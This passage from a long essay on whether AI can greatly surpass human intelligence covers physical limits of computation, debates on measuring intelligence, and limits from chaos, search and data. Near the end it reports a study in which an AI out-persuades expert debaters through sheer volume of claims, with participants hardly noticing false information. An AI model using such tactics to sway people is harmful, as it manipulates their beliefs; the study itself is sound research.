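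On Carlsmith's best guess, a single V100 chip would run a brain-equivalent program at a tenth of human speed, even though its transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. A machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would need 10¹⁹ operations a second, or 100,000 of these chips, which would cost about a billion dollars at Carlsmith's price of about $10,000 each. Memory can be a harder constraint than processing speed. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths for his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

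Distance also limits how fast a machine can think. A machine running at 10,000 times human speed would do a millisecond of human thinking in 100 nanoseconds, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. A very fast mind would have to be compact because signals take longer to cross a larger one, as they do in an elephant's brain.

### The energy calculation

Speed depends on how much hardware someone buys, so a fairer way to measure the room above the brain is to fix the energy supply and ask how much computation it could pay for. The physicist Rolf Landauer found the relevant limit in 1961. Erasing a bit means putting it into a standard state, say 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws that govern particles never let two different states merge into one, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 has to survive somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules,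 which is heat. The least energy this takes is

*kT* ln 2 per bit,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the limit is about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A brain uses up to about 20 watts, which at the Landauer limit is enough for about 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. An ordinary computer erases many bits in each operation, because it discards its inputs and intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient current design for multiplying two *n*-bit numbers erases 8*n*² bits, which is 128 for 4-bit numbers and 512 for 8-bit numbers. So 100 to 1,000 erasures per operation is a reasonable range.

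With 1,000 erasures per operation, 20 watts could power 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 7,000 times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. With 100 erasures per operation, the ratio is about 70,000. Both ratios depend heavily on the estimate for the brain.

| Operations a second that match a brain | Room at 20 watts, 1,000 erasures per operation | Room at 20 watts, 100 erasures per operation |
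|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 670,000 times | 6.7 million times |
| 10¹⁵ | 6,700 times | 67,000 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 67 times | 670 times |
| 10²¹ | None (0.007) | None (0.07) |

If matching a brain took 10²¹ operations a second, an ordinary computer running on 20 watts could not do it, even at the Landauer limit. Carlsmith uses the limit partly to argue that the requirement probably isn't much higher than 10²¹.

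The energy used by neural signals is also evidence of room above the brain, and it doesn't depend on counting operations. One signal from a neuron in the cortex uses 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times *kT*, and the physicist David Wolpert points out that it passes on only a single bit. Cells are much more efficient when they build proteins, using only about ten times the Landauer limit for each step. A brain whose signals use billions of times the minimum energy is probably not close to the best use of 20 watts.

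Engineers may be able to reach only part of this room. Carlsmith reports that computers use 10⁵ to 10⁶ times the Landauer minimum for each bit they erase, and that experts expect progress to level off between 10³ and 10⁵ times the minimum. At 10³, by his best guess of how much computing the brain does, a machine using the same power could do 7–70 times as much, down from 7,000–70,000 times at the minimum. At 10⁵, it would do less than the brain. The V100 is much less efficient than either, since matching the brain on the same guess would take ten of them, using 3,000 watts. Conventional chips might therefore never beat a brain by much on 20 watts.

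Reversible computing could get past the Landauer limit, which applies only to erasing information. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps, which erase nothing. For example, a computer that adds two numbers and keeps one of them alongside the sum can always recover the other. The extra memory and time this takes seem manageable, but the hardware would have to waste almost no energy. To do the reversible equivalent of one V100 operation with less energy than it takes to erase a bit, engineers would need to make the chip about a billion times more efficient.

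### More than 20 watts

A machine can use far more power than a brain's 20 watts. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. If all of that power went to V100 chips, ignoring cooling and memory, the data centre could run about 330,000 of them and perform 3.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. That is about 33,000 times Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, and between 330 and 3.3 million times across the range he finds plausible. So even with chips from 2017, a large data centre could have roughly the same advantage over a brain as a perfect conventional computer running on 20 watts.

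Other limits on computation depend on mass. The mathematician Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no system of mass *m*, living or artificial, can process more than

*mc*²/*h* bits per second,

where *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant. His reasoning was that a computer has to represent information physically, for instance by different energy levels. It cannot use more energy than its mass contains, *mc*², and quantum mechanics limits how finely anyone can tell energies apart in a given time. The formula gives about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram, which Bremermann rounded up to 2 × 10⁴⁷ for each gram.

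The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Lloyd relies on a later theorem, which says that a quantum system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to change from one state to a clearly distinct one, where *ħ* is *h*/2π. A computer can therefore perform at most

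2*E*/π*ħ* operations per second.

One kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This is exactly four times the result of Bremermann's formula, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Dividing the energy among more processors would not raise the limit, because each would run more slowly.

A one-litre computer at this limit would have converted all its matter into energy. Lloyd calculates that it could store about 10³¹ bits at a temperature of nearly 600 million degrees, and compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's power output. He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter in which each atomic nucleus stores a bit, and calculates that it could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental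 gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that the limits of real clocks reduce this to 10³⁹ if the machine does one operation at a time.

The lower figure is still 10²⁴ times Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, but heat would stop an ordinary computer long before it reached that rate. If each of 10⁴⁰ operations a second erased one bit at body temperature, the machine would need 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a million times what humanity uses. If the physics behind Bremermann's and Lloyd's limits is right, a given mass has a maximum rate of computation. But for any machine that people are likely to build, the cost of energy and the difficulty of removing heat matter far more than those limits.

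### What computation buys

All these ratios measure computation, and more computation does not necessarily produce more intelligence. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, 400 times Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, but nobody had the software to make it do a person's job. Producing software by machine learning also takes far more computation than running it afterwards.

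The largest brains, such as the sperm whale's, don't belong to the most intelligent animals, which gives reason to doubt that extra hardware increases intelligence. Much of the extra tissue probably handles the larger body's additional muscle fibres and skin nerves. Across species, the number of neurons in the cortex and the speed of their signals predict intelligence better than brain size does, so extra hardware may help if it is of the right kind.

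How much extra computation helps also depends on the method. Bremermann calculated that a computer the size of the Earth, running at his limit for the Earth's whole age, could process about 10⁹³ bits. He compared this with an estimate of 10¹²⁰ possible move sequences in chess and concluded that speed alone would not solve such problems. A program that tries every combination of yes-or-no choices has twice as much to do for each added choice, so 70,000 times as much computation would let it handle only 16 more. Good chess players, by contrast, ignore nearly all the possible sequences. A machine with 70,000 times a brain's computation might run tens of thousands of human-like minds, if someone had the software for one, but it could support a much better mind only if there were a method that used the extra computation well.

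## Whether intelligence is one quantity and whether it has a maximum

A machine might do tens of thousands of times as much computation as a brain, but we can call it smarter than us only if "smarter" has a meaning that applies to very different minds. Several critics say it has no such meaning. If they are right, there is no single quantity to measure, so nobody can say how far AI could surpass people or whether intelligence has a maximum.

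### Smarter at what

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" means nothing. He said evolution produced something more like a bush, with every living species at the tip of its own branch, than the ladder people imagine climbing from insects through mice and chimpanzees to us. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expected machines to exceed us in some dimensions and fall short in others, because engineers usually can't improve one quality without giving up some of another.

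The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) raised much the same objection in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He complained that predictions of doom treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to an omniscient machine. He regards any intelligent system as "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others", and thinks it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Arnold (2026) interviewed the philosopher Tim Crane, who also finds the idea of intelligence problematic and thinks that AI makers understand it too narrowly.

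In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) answered Alexander again in November, at much greater length. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, awards Pinker a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir". But mechanisms can still differ in power, as engines do.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass people. He compares Pinker's objection to a joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), which argues that no machine could be larger than a human. Size also has many dimensions, and it isn't obvious whether a short, fat person is bigger than a tall, thin one. But a word that is vague in close cases can still be clear in extreme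 ones, and a cruise ship is plainly bigger than any person.

The cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person because it exceeds a person in length, width, height and weight. "Smarter" can be defined in the same way, without a single scale. If one system does at least as well as another at every task, and better at some, it comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. GPT-6 is in roughly that position relative to GPT-2. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires roughly the same relative to people, namely much better performance in virtually all domains. So the objection doesn't make superintelligence meaningless, but it is a good objection to sweeping statements about current systems, which beat people at some tasks and lose at others. Anyone who calls such a system smarter or less smart than us has to decide how much each task counts.

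Alexander accepts that AI's abilities are uneven, but expects even the weakest to pass the human level if improvement continues. This assumes that every ability that matters will keep improving until then. His evidence is partly that earlier doubts about AI proved wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls a 2022 email exchange in which Pinker, Marcus and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there, but GPT-4 could. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news summary of Pinker's open letter, reports that he admitted underestimating how capable language models would become.

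That record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says progress is about to stop, but it is much weaker evidence about how far progress can go. Alexander expects improvement to level off eventually, though he sees "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point". The record alone also gives no compelling reason to place it far above human level.

### What a common factor shows

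Alexander also cites the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the factor behind these correlations *g*. According to Alexander, researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. The writer Richard Hanania suggested to Pinker that debates about *g* had led people to picture intelligence as one linear scale for all species and machines. That is a much broader claim than a correlation among people's test scores.

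For AI, Alexander relies on Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) compared the scores of about a hundred language models on tests of knowledge, everyday reasoning, mathematics and programming. A single factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation. High correlations between tests are enough to produce such a figure. If each of *m* tests has the same correlation *r* with every other, the largest factor accounts for a share of

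(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*m*.

With eight tests and a correlation of 0.77, that comes to 80 per cent.

A factor like this can appear even when the things measured are separate. Large cities have more restaurants, hospitals and burglaries than small ones, so a statistician would find that one factor, population, explains most of the differences in all three. The factor is real, and it makes sense to call one city bigger than another, but having more restaurants doesn't give a city more hospitals. Language models likewise differ enormously in size and in the amount of data and computation used to train them, which would make their scores rise together even if translation and arithmetic relied on separate machinery. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed more than a century ago that many small, independent abilities can produce a factor like *g*, provided each test draws on a large number of them.

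For forecasting, the mechanism may not matter much. If more data and computation have improved nearly everything at once, they will probably continue to do so for a while, which supports Alexander's claim that each generation is better across the board. But the factor isn't evidence of how people compare with models, because Ruan and colleagues compared models only with other models. A person and a model could have the same average score but quite different strengths. The remaining 20 per cent could include an important ability, such as learning on the job.

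Alexander's other example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, with which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and predicts the model's score as

1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

It then looks for the values that best fit the known scores. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. But the formula gives each model only one capability value, so the index can't be independent evidence that a single number is enough. Its units are also arbitrary. If Epoch doubled every *C* and *D* and halved every *a*, all the predictions would stay the same.

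### A measure with a maximum

Benchmarks cover only the tasks that people have thought of testing. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any possible mind. They collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they expressed this as a formula. The intelligence of an agent *π* is

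Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could produce, such as a game or a simulated world. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The weights add up to no more than 1, and no reward exceeds 1, so every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

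A theoretical agent that Hutter calls AIXI gets the highest possible score, because it maximises the formula itself. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. Computers can only approximate AIXI, because running it exactly would mean working through every program, including those that never finish, and Turing proved that no general method can identify those.

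AIXI also supports part of what Pinker says, because even the best possible mind on this measure would be far from omniscient. AIXI starts without knowing which environment it is in and can find out only by observing, so it makes mistakes.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) suggests that a maximum would not necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion, because he thinks intelligence can keep getting closer to the maximum without reaching it. He contrasts tic-tac-toe with chess. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so in a world that consisted only of that game, extra speed would improve nothing. Chess has a perfect strategy too, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game, but this takes far too much computation to carry out. Chess programs can therefore keep improving without ever playing perfectly.

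Hutter then asks where people are on the scale. We might be so far below AIXI that the rise of machines would look like an explosion to us, even though it must end somewhere. Or we might be so close that machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but not incomprehensible. Behaviour people once called irrational often turns out to be rational once someone identifies the right goal, which is one reason to suspect that we are close. Hutter writes of the idea that we are already near-optimal, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." We are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, in ways that speed alone doesn't explain, and he knows of no good argument that the series should end near us.

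Their formula is unlikely to settle the matter. Nobody can calculate *K* in general, let alone add up a person's rewards over infinitely many environments. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer can run, some language puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. If people are computable, as most of the field assumes, a suitable language would put us near the top. How close we are to the maximum therefore depends on the language, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

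### How the scale changes the distance

Even when people agree on what to measure, the distance to the maximum depends on the scale they choose. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence *I* rises steadily towards the maximum of 1. If he uses 1/(1 − *I*) instead, the same program scores 2 when *I* is 0.5 and 1,000 when *I* is 0.999, and its score goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1. This is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but the program is still improving only a little at a time. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible.

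Chess players have their own scale, the Elo rating. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game. If we ignore draws, each step of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

| Rating advantage | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

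If a player gains 400 Elo points a year against a fixed opponent, its rating rises in a straight line, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its expected score levels off just below 100 per cent. The odds are nearly equal to Hutter's second measure, 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of winning, because that measure is always the odds plus one. Two people could therefore agree on the result of every game and still disagree about whether the player has nearly stopped improving or is improving exponentially.

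The sensible scale is probably the one that fits the consequences we care about. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it. A worker who gets 99 per cent of steps right is almost as good per step as one who gets 99.9 per cent right, but the first will complete about one job in 23,000 and the second more than one in three. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, competition could likewise let a tiny difference in intelligence decide which of them survive or hold power, much as a split second can decide a race.

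Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* similarly criticizes Altman, who wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He also claimed that the economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential. A linear increase makes sense only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of intelligence, and nobody has shown that they do.

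We can restate most of Altman's claim without such a scale. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, and value grows exponentially with intelligence, then each doubling of resources multiplies value by a fixed factor. Altman claims super-exponential growth, which would make value rise faster still. Economists could check either version against what companies spend and earn, without measuring intelligence. Earnings are a poor measure of intelligence itself, as the same essay points out, because demand can change while the system stays the same.

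### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks AI could surpass us only in speed and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain. He thinks human thought made a jump similar to that of computers. Early calculating machines could do only certain jobs, but once a machine could run any program, later machines could only be faster or have more memory. If he is right, no mind could surpass us the way we surpass chimpanzees, and we could use computers to add speed and memory to our own minds.

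The success of science gives some support to the idea that we could understand every possible explanation. Our brains evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet some of us understand quantum mechanics, which is far removed from that life. But the comparison with computers proves less than it seems to, because a person who carries out a computation by hand may still not understand the result. The idea is a conjecture, and it is hard to refute because an explanation beyond our understanding might look like noise to us.

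Minds could also differ in method, even if their speed and memory were equal. Suppose two equally fast computers have to sort a billion names. One compares every name with every other, which takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. The other sorts small groups and merges them, which takes about 3 × 10¹⁰, some 17 million times fewer. Both computers can run any program, so the difference comes entirely from which program each is running. A mind could have a similar advantage in how it searches for explanations. People can often learn a better method, as Deutsch could reply, but a human brain couldn't use one that requires holding ten thousand items in mind at once unless a machine did most of the thinking.

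Whether he is right may not matter for conclusions about power. Hutter notes that if machines had reached maximum intelligence and people were not far below it, people could record the machines' activity and understand it by replaying it in slow motion. But if the machines thought 10,000 times as fast as people, replaying one year of their thought at human speed would take 10,000 years. People would understand the machines' decisions in principle, but would learn of them much too late to respond.

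### Chollet's learning efficiency

Chollet has a different reason for thinking that intelligence has a maximum. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines it as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which roughly means how quickly a system learns new things. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* explains his reasoning: performance on a task isn't enough, because training and prior knowledge can hide a system's inability to generalise. In simplified form, his measure is

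skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over a range of tasks. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three days of training. A person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. On Chollet's definition, a professional could therefore be more intelligent than a program that beats them every time.

In a more recent post on X, Chollet called it a misconception to see intelligence as an unbounded quantity like height. He described it as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and compared increasing it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, more polishing makes little difference. He allowed that even smart individuals fall short of the bound. He also allowed that machines would have other advantages, such as speed and memory, but thought people could get much of the same benefit from external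 tools.

Learning efficiency surely has an upper bound. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most one bit of information, so nobody can reliably identify one of a million possibilities in fewer than 20 questions. Someone who needs 40 can improve by at most a factor of two. Nobody has measured how close people come to the bound across the full range of things worth learning. We start life well prepared to learn about objects, faces and other people's intentions. It would be surprising if the same preparation were close to ideal for protein chemistry, where an efficient learner might need different assumptions.

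Even if efficiency has a maximum, a system can also do more by using more resources. A heat engine that turns 40 per cent of its heat into work can never become more than two and a half times as efficient. But a large power station produces about ten thousand times as much power as a car engine, mainly because it burns more fuel. Similarly, a system that learns less from each example than a person does can become far more skilled if it has far more examples. It could count as superintelligent on Bostrom's definition, which concerns performance, and as less intelligent than a child on Chollet's. Performance usually seems the better guide to power, but efficiency matters more where experience is scarce, such as in a new kind of war.

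### Ceilings at different heights

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) expects AI's growth in intelligence to reach a limit eventually, which he notes could be conceptual or practical, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI that helps build its successors. AIXI's score is a conceptual limit, a maximum to intelligence itself. Practical limits could come from resources, hardware, algorithms or data, and growth would stop at the lowest of them. A single limit near the human level would be enough to stop AI there, but anyone who predicts this should be able to say which limit and why.

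Limits on resources and hardware are unlikely to cap intelligence at the human level. Energy and materials are finite, and chips will stop improving at some point, but neither limit depends on the size of a human brain. A large data centre can probably already do far more computation than a brain can.

Algorithms have limits as well, and for some problems mathematicians know exactly what they are. Any method that sorts a billion names by comparing them in pairs needs nearly 3 × 10¹⁰ comparisons in the worst case, so the merging method is already close to the best possible. Nobody has a comparable result for learning or scientific research, so the best possible algorithm for those could be slightly or vastly better than the brain's.

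Data is a more serious candidate because it could impose a limit near human level. Language models learn largely from what people have written, and a system that only imitated people might not become much better than they are. It could still become somewhat better. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it reached a rating of about 1,500. When the model played the move it assigned the highest probability, the blunders of individual players tended to cancel out.

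To go much further, a system needs a source of information other than human examples. AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go to determine who had won each game, and a program that checks proofs can provide the same kind of feedback in mathematics. In medicine or politics, the information has to come from the world, as Pinker says, and it often comes slowly. That limits how fast a system can learn, but it doesn't obviously cap its intelligence near the human level, since people learn from the same world.

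Progress could also stall before it reached any of these limits, because money ran out, governments intervened or each improvement became too expensive. A stall wouldn't show that nothing better was possible. Someone with more money or a new idea might start again decades later.

We also cannot work out how high a ceiling is from the early part of a growth curve. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, the growth rate is *k*(1 − *A*/*K*), where *A* is the current level, *K* is the ceiling and *k* is the growth rate without a ceiling. If *A* starts at 1, a ceiling of 1,000 reduces the initial growth rate by 0.1 per cent, and a ceiling of a million reduces it by 0.0001 per cent. No measurement of AI progress is nearly precise enough to distinguish these two ceilings.

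## Where machines have passed people and where more thinking stops helping

Even if intelligence has no ceiling near the human level, a particular task may have one, as tic-tac-toe does. Few important tasks are that simple, but in many, each gain in intelligence helps less than the one before, and we can sometimes calculate how much less.

### Chaos, search and missing data

In a chaotic system, a small error about the present grows into a large error about the future. Suppose that errors double every two days, which is roughly what happens with large weather patterns. A forecast that starts with an error of *e* then has, after *t* days, an error of

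*e* × 2^(*t*/2).

If the initial error *e* doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*, the forecast stays useful for 2 log₂(*E*/*e*) days. Measuring ten times as accurately adds about 6.6 days (2 log₂ 10), however good the measurements already were. To see 100 days further ahead, meteorologists would have to measure the atmosphere about 10¹⁵ times as accurately.

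The real atmosphere may be even less predictable. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small disturbances grow faster than large ones. If so, each improvement in measurement would lengthen the forecast by less than the last. For example, if halving the initial error added two days, and each further halving added half as much as the one before, no improvement in measurement could add more than four days.

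These limits apply to prediction, but controlling a system often takes much less prediction than forecasting it does. A driver can't predict where every car on the road will be in ten minutes, but gets home by correcting course every second. So chaos is a good reason to doubt that a machine could plan the next decade in detail, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could achieve a goal by reacting quickly.

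Other problems involve no uncertainty but are still too large to solve by brute force. A program that tries every combination does twice as much work for each added yes-or-no decision, so a million times more computation lets it handle only about 20 more decisions. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) uses this kind of exponential growth to argue against stories in which a superintelligence removes every obstacle to its goal. The superintelligence would have to list hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and every other possible threat, find a remedy for each, and then check how the remedies interact. Metal beams stop termites, for example, but they rust. He concludes that no agent could finish the task, even if every particle in the universe were computing for it.

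This is a good argument that nobody can find the best possible plan, but generals have won wars without one. They need a sense of which possibilities to ignore. A plan with 200 yes-or-no decisions has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ versions, but a planner who can see the right answer to 180 of those decisions has only about a million versions left to try. Heylighen himself thinks that language models avoid this explosion of possibilities because they have learned from human writing what is relevant. A better sense of relevance could therefore help far more than a faster computer. In 2018 DeepMind reported that its chess program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, by 155 wins to 6 with the other games drawn, although it examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second. Some problems can't be narrowed down in this way. For example, cryptographers design ciphers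 so that, as far as anyone knows, no partial insight into the key makes the rest easier to find.

The third limit is that only experiments can supply some facts. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds cures a disease in mice, and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time would take about 42 years on average. If the compounds still work when mixed, a cleverer researcher can test half the remaining candidates together each time and finish in ten months. But nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities, so no mind could guarantee an answer in nine months without already knowing something about which compounds are likely to work. Calculation sometimes supplies such knowledge, as when DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, but AlphaFold learned from structures that people had spent decades measuring.

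Random variation also forces researchers to collect more data. By the usual statistical standards, they need about 1,560 patients in each of two groups to detect that a drug raises the recovery rate from 50 to 55 per cent. Even a brilliant statistician measuring the same outcome would need nearly as many.

### The claim that people are already near the limit

People could be far below these limits on most tasks, or already close to them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also expect society to adopt AI slowly, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people are already close on many tasks. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think people's power comes from technology and not from their brains, which have hardly changed since before people had much technology. They see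 speed as our main biological limitation. It is decisive in chess, but they think it is irrelevant in most areas. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and stay in charge of the overall system.

Elsewhere they expect a high "irreducible error", the error that remains because events are partly random. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that these predictions need to be more precise. For example, it isn't clear how much to allow for people's limited patience or poor calibration, such as feeling 90 per cent sure of things that happen 70 per cent of the time.

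Heylighen cites their argument and makes a similar one. He accepts that more computation greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proving theorems, coding and chess. But most decisions concern people, markets or the weather, and there he expects diminishing returns because reliable information is limited. No system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has moment-to-moment data on people's feelings. That seems right, but a police force or an insurer could benefit from much less precise predictions.

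Narayanan and Kapoor also write that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. This claim is very hard to refute. In chess, a person with a computer can do at least as well as the computer alone by always playing its move, but then the person contributes nothing. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are more informative because they compare AI with people who have only simple tools.

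### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

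| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control group (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average.

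The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader gave them false information.

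In a fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations. The setting also favoured the AI in some ways. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. The participants were paid volunteers who read long messages from a stranger,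 which most voters would not do, and voters might trust a friend more than any stranger.

Strictly speaking, the prediction about persuasion remains untested, because changing one's opinion of a policy requires no sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests that use small donations, since people often give to charity voluntarily. But the results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. The AI's effect was about one and a half times as large as that of world-class debaters, so the debaters were not near the limit of what a short conversation can achieve. The AI also won through speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought rarely mattered. The tie at human speed supports them on a different point, since it suggests that the AI's arguments were no better than the debaters' and that it simply delivered more of them.

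### Forecasting

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 that it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a chance *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term is the irreducible error. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, it is 0.21, which is the score a perfect forecaster should expect. A forecaster who says 60 per cent should expect 0.22. That small difference could be worth a lot of money. If the market price implied 60 per cent, a bettor who knew the chance was 70 per cent and staked a quarter of their money each time would typically have almost nine times their starting money after 100 such bets.

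The irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster can find out. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how the company's agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files to answer one question. The outcome may no longer be uncertain to someone who has read the results. The forecaster thinks an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

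AI forecasters have improved quickly. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people still outperformed AI, and projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, suggested that AI had reached parity with superforecasters, the people with the best records. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth. It also mentions a Preseen developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is weak evidence of skill, because when enough people bet, a few will be extremely lucky.

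The same caution applies to placings in the Cup. *Telling the Future* calls such placings closer to "exhibition results" than to the results of a strict head-to-head contest. It also notes that parity on ForecastBench means only that the difference is too small to detect.

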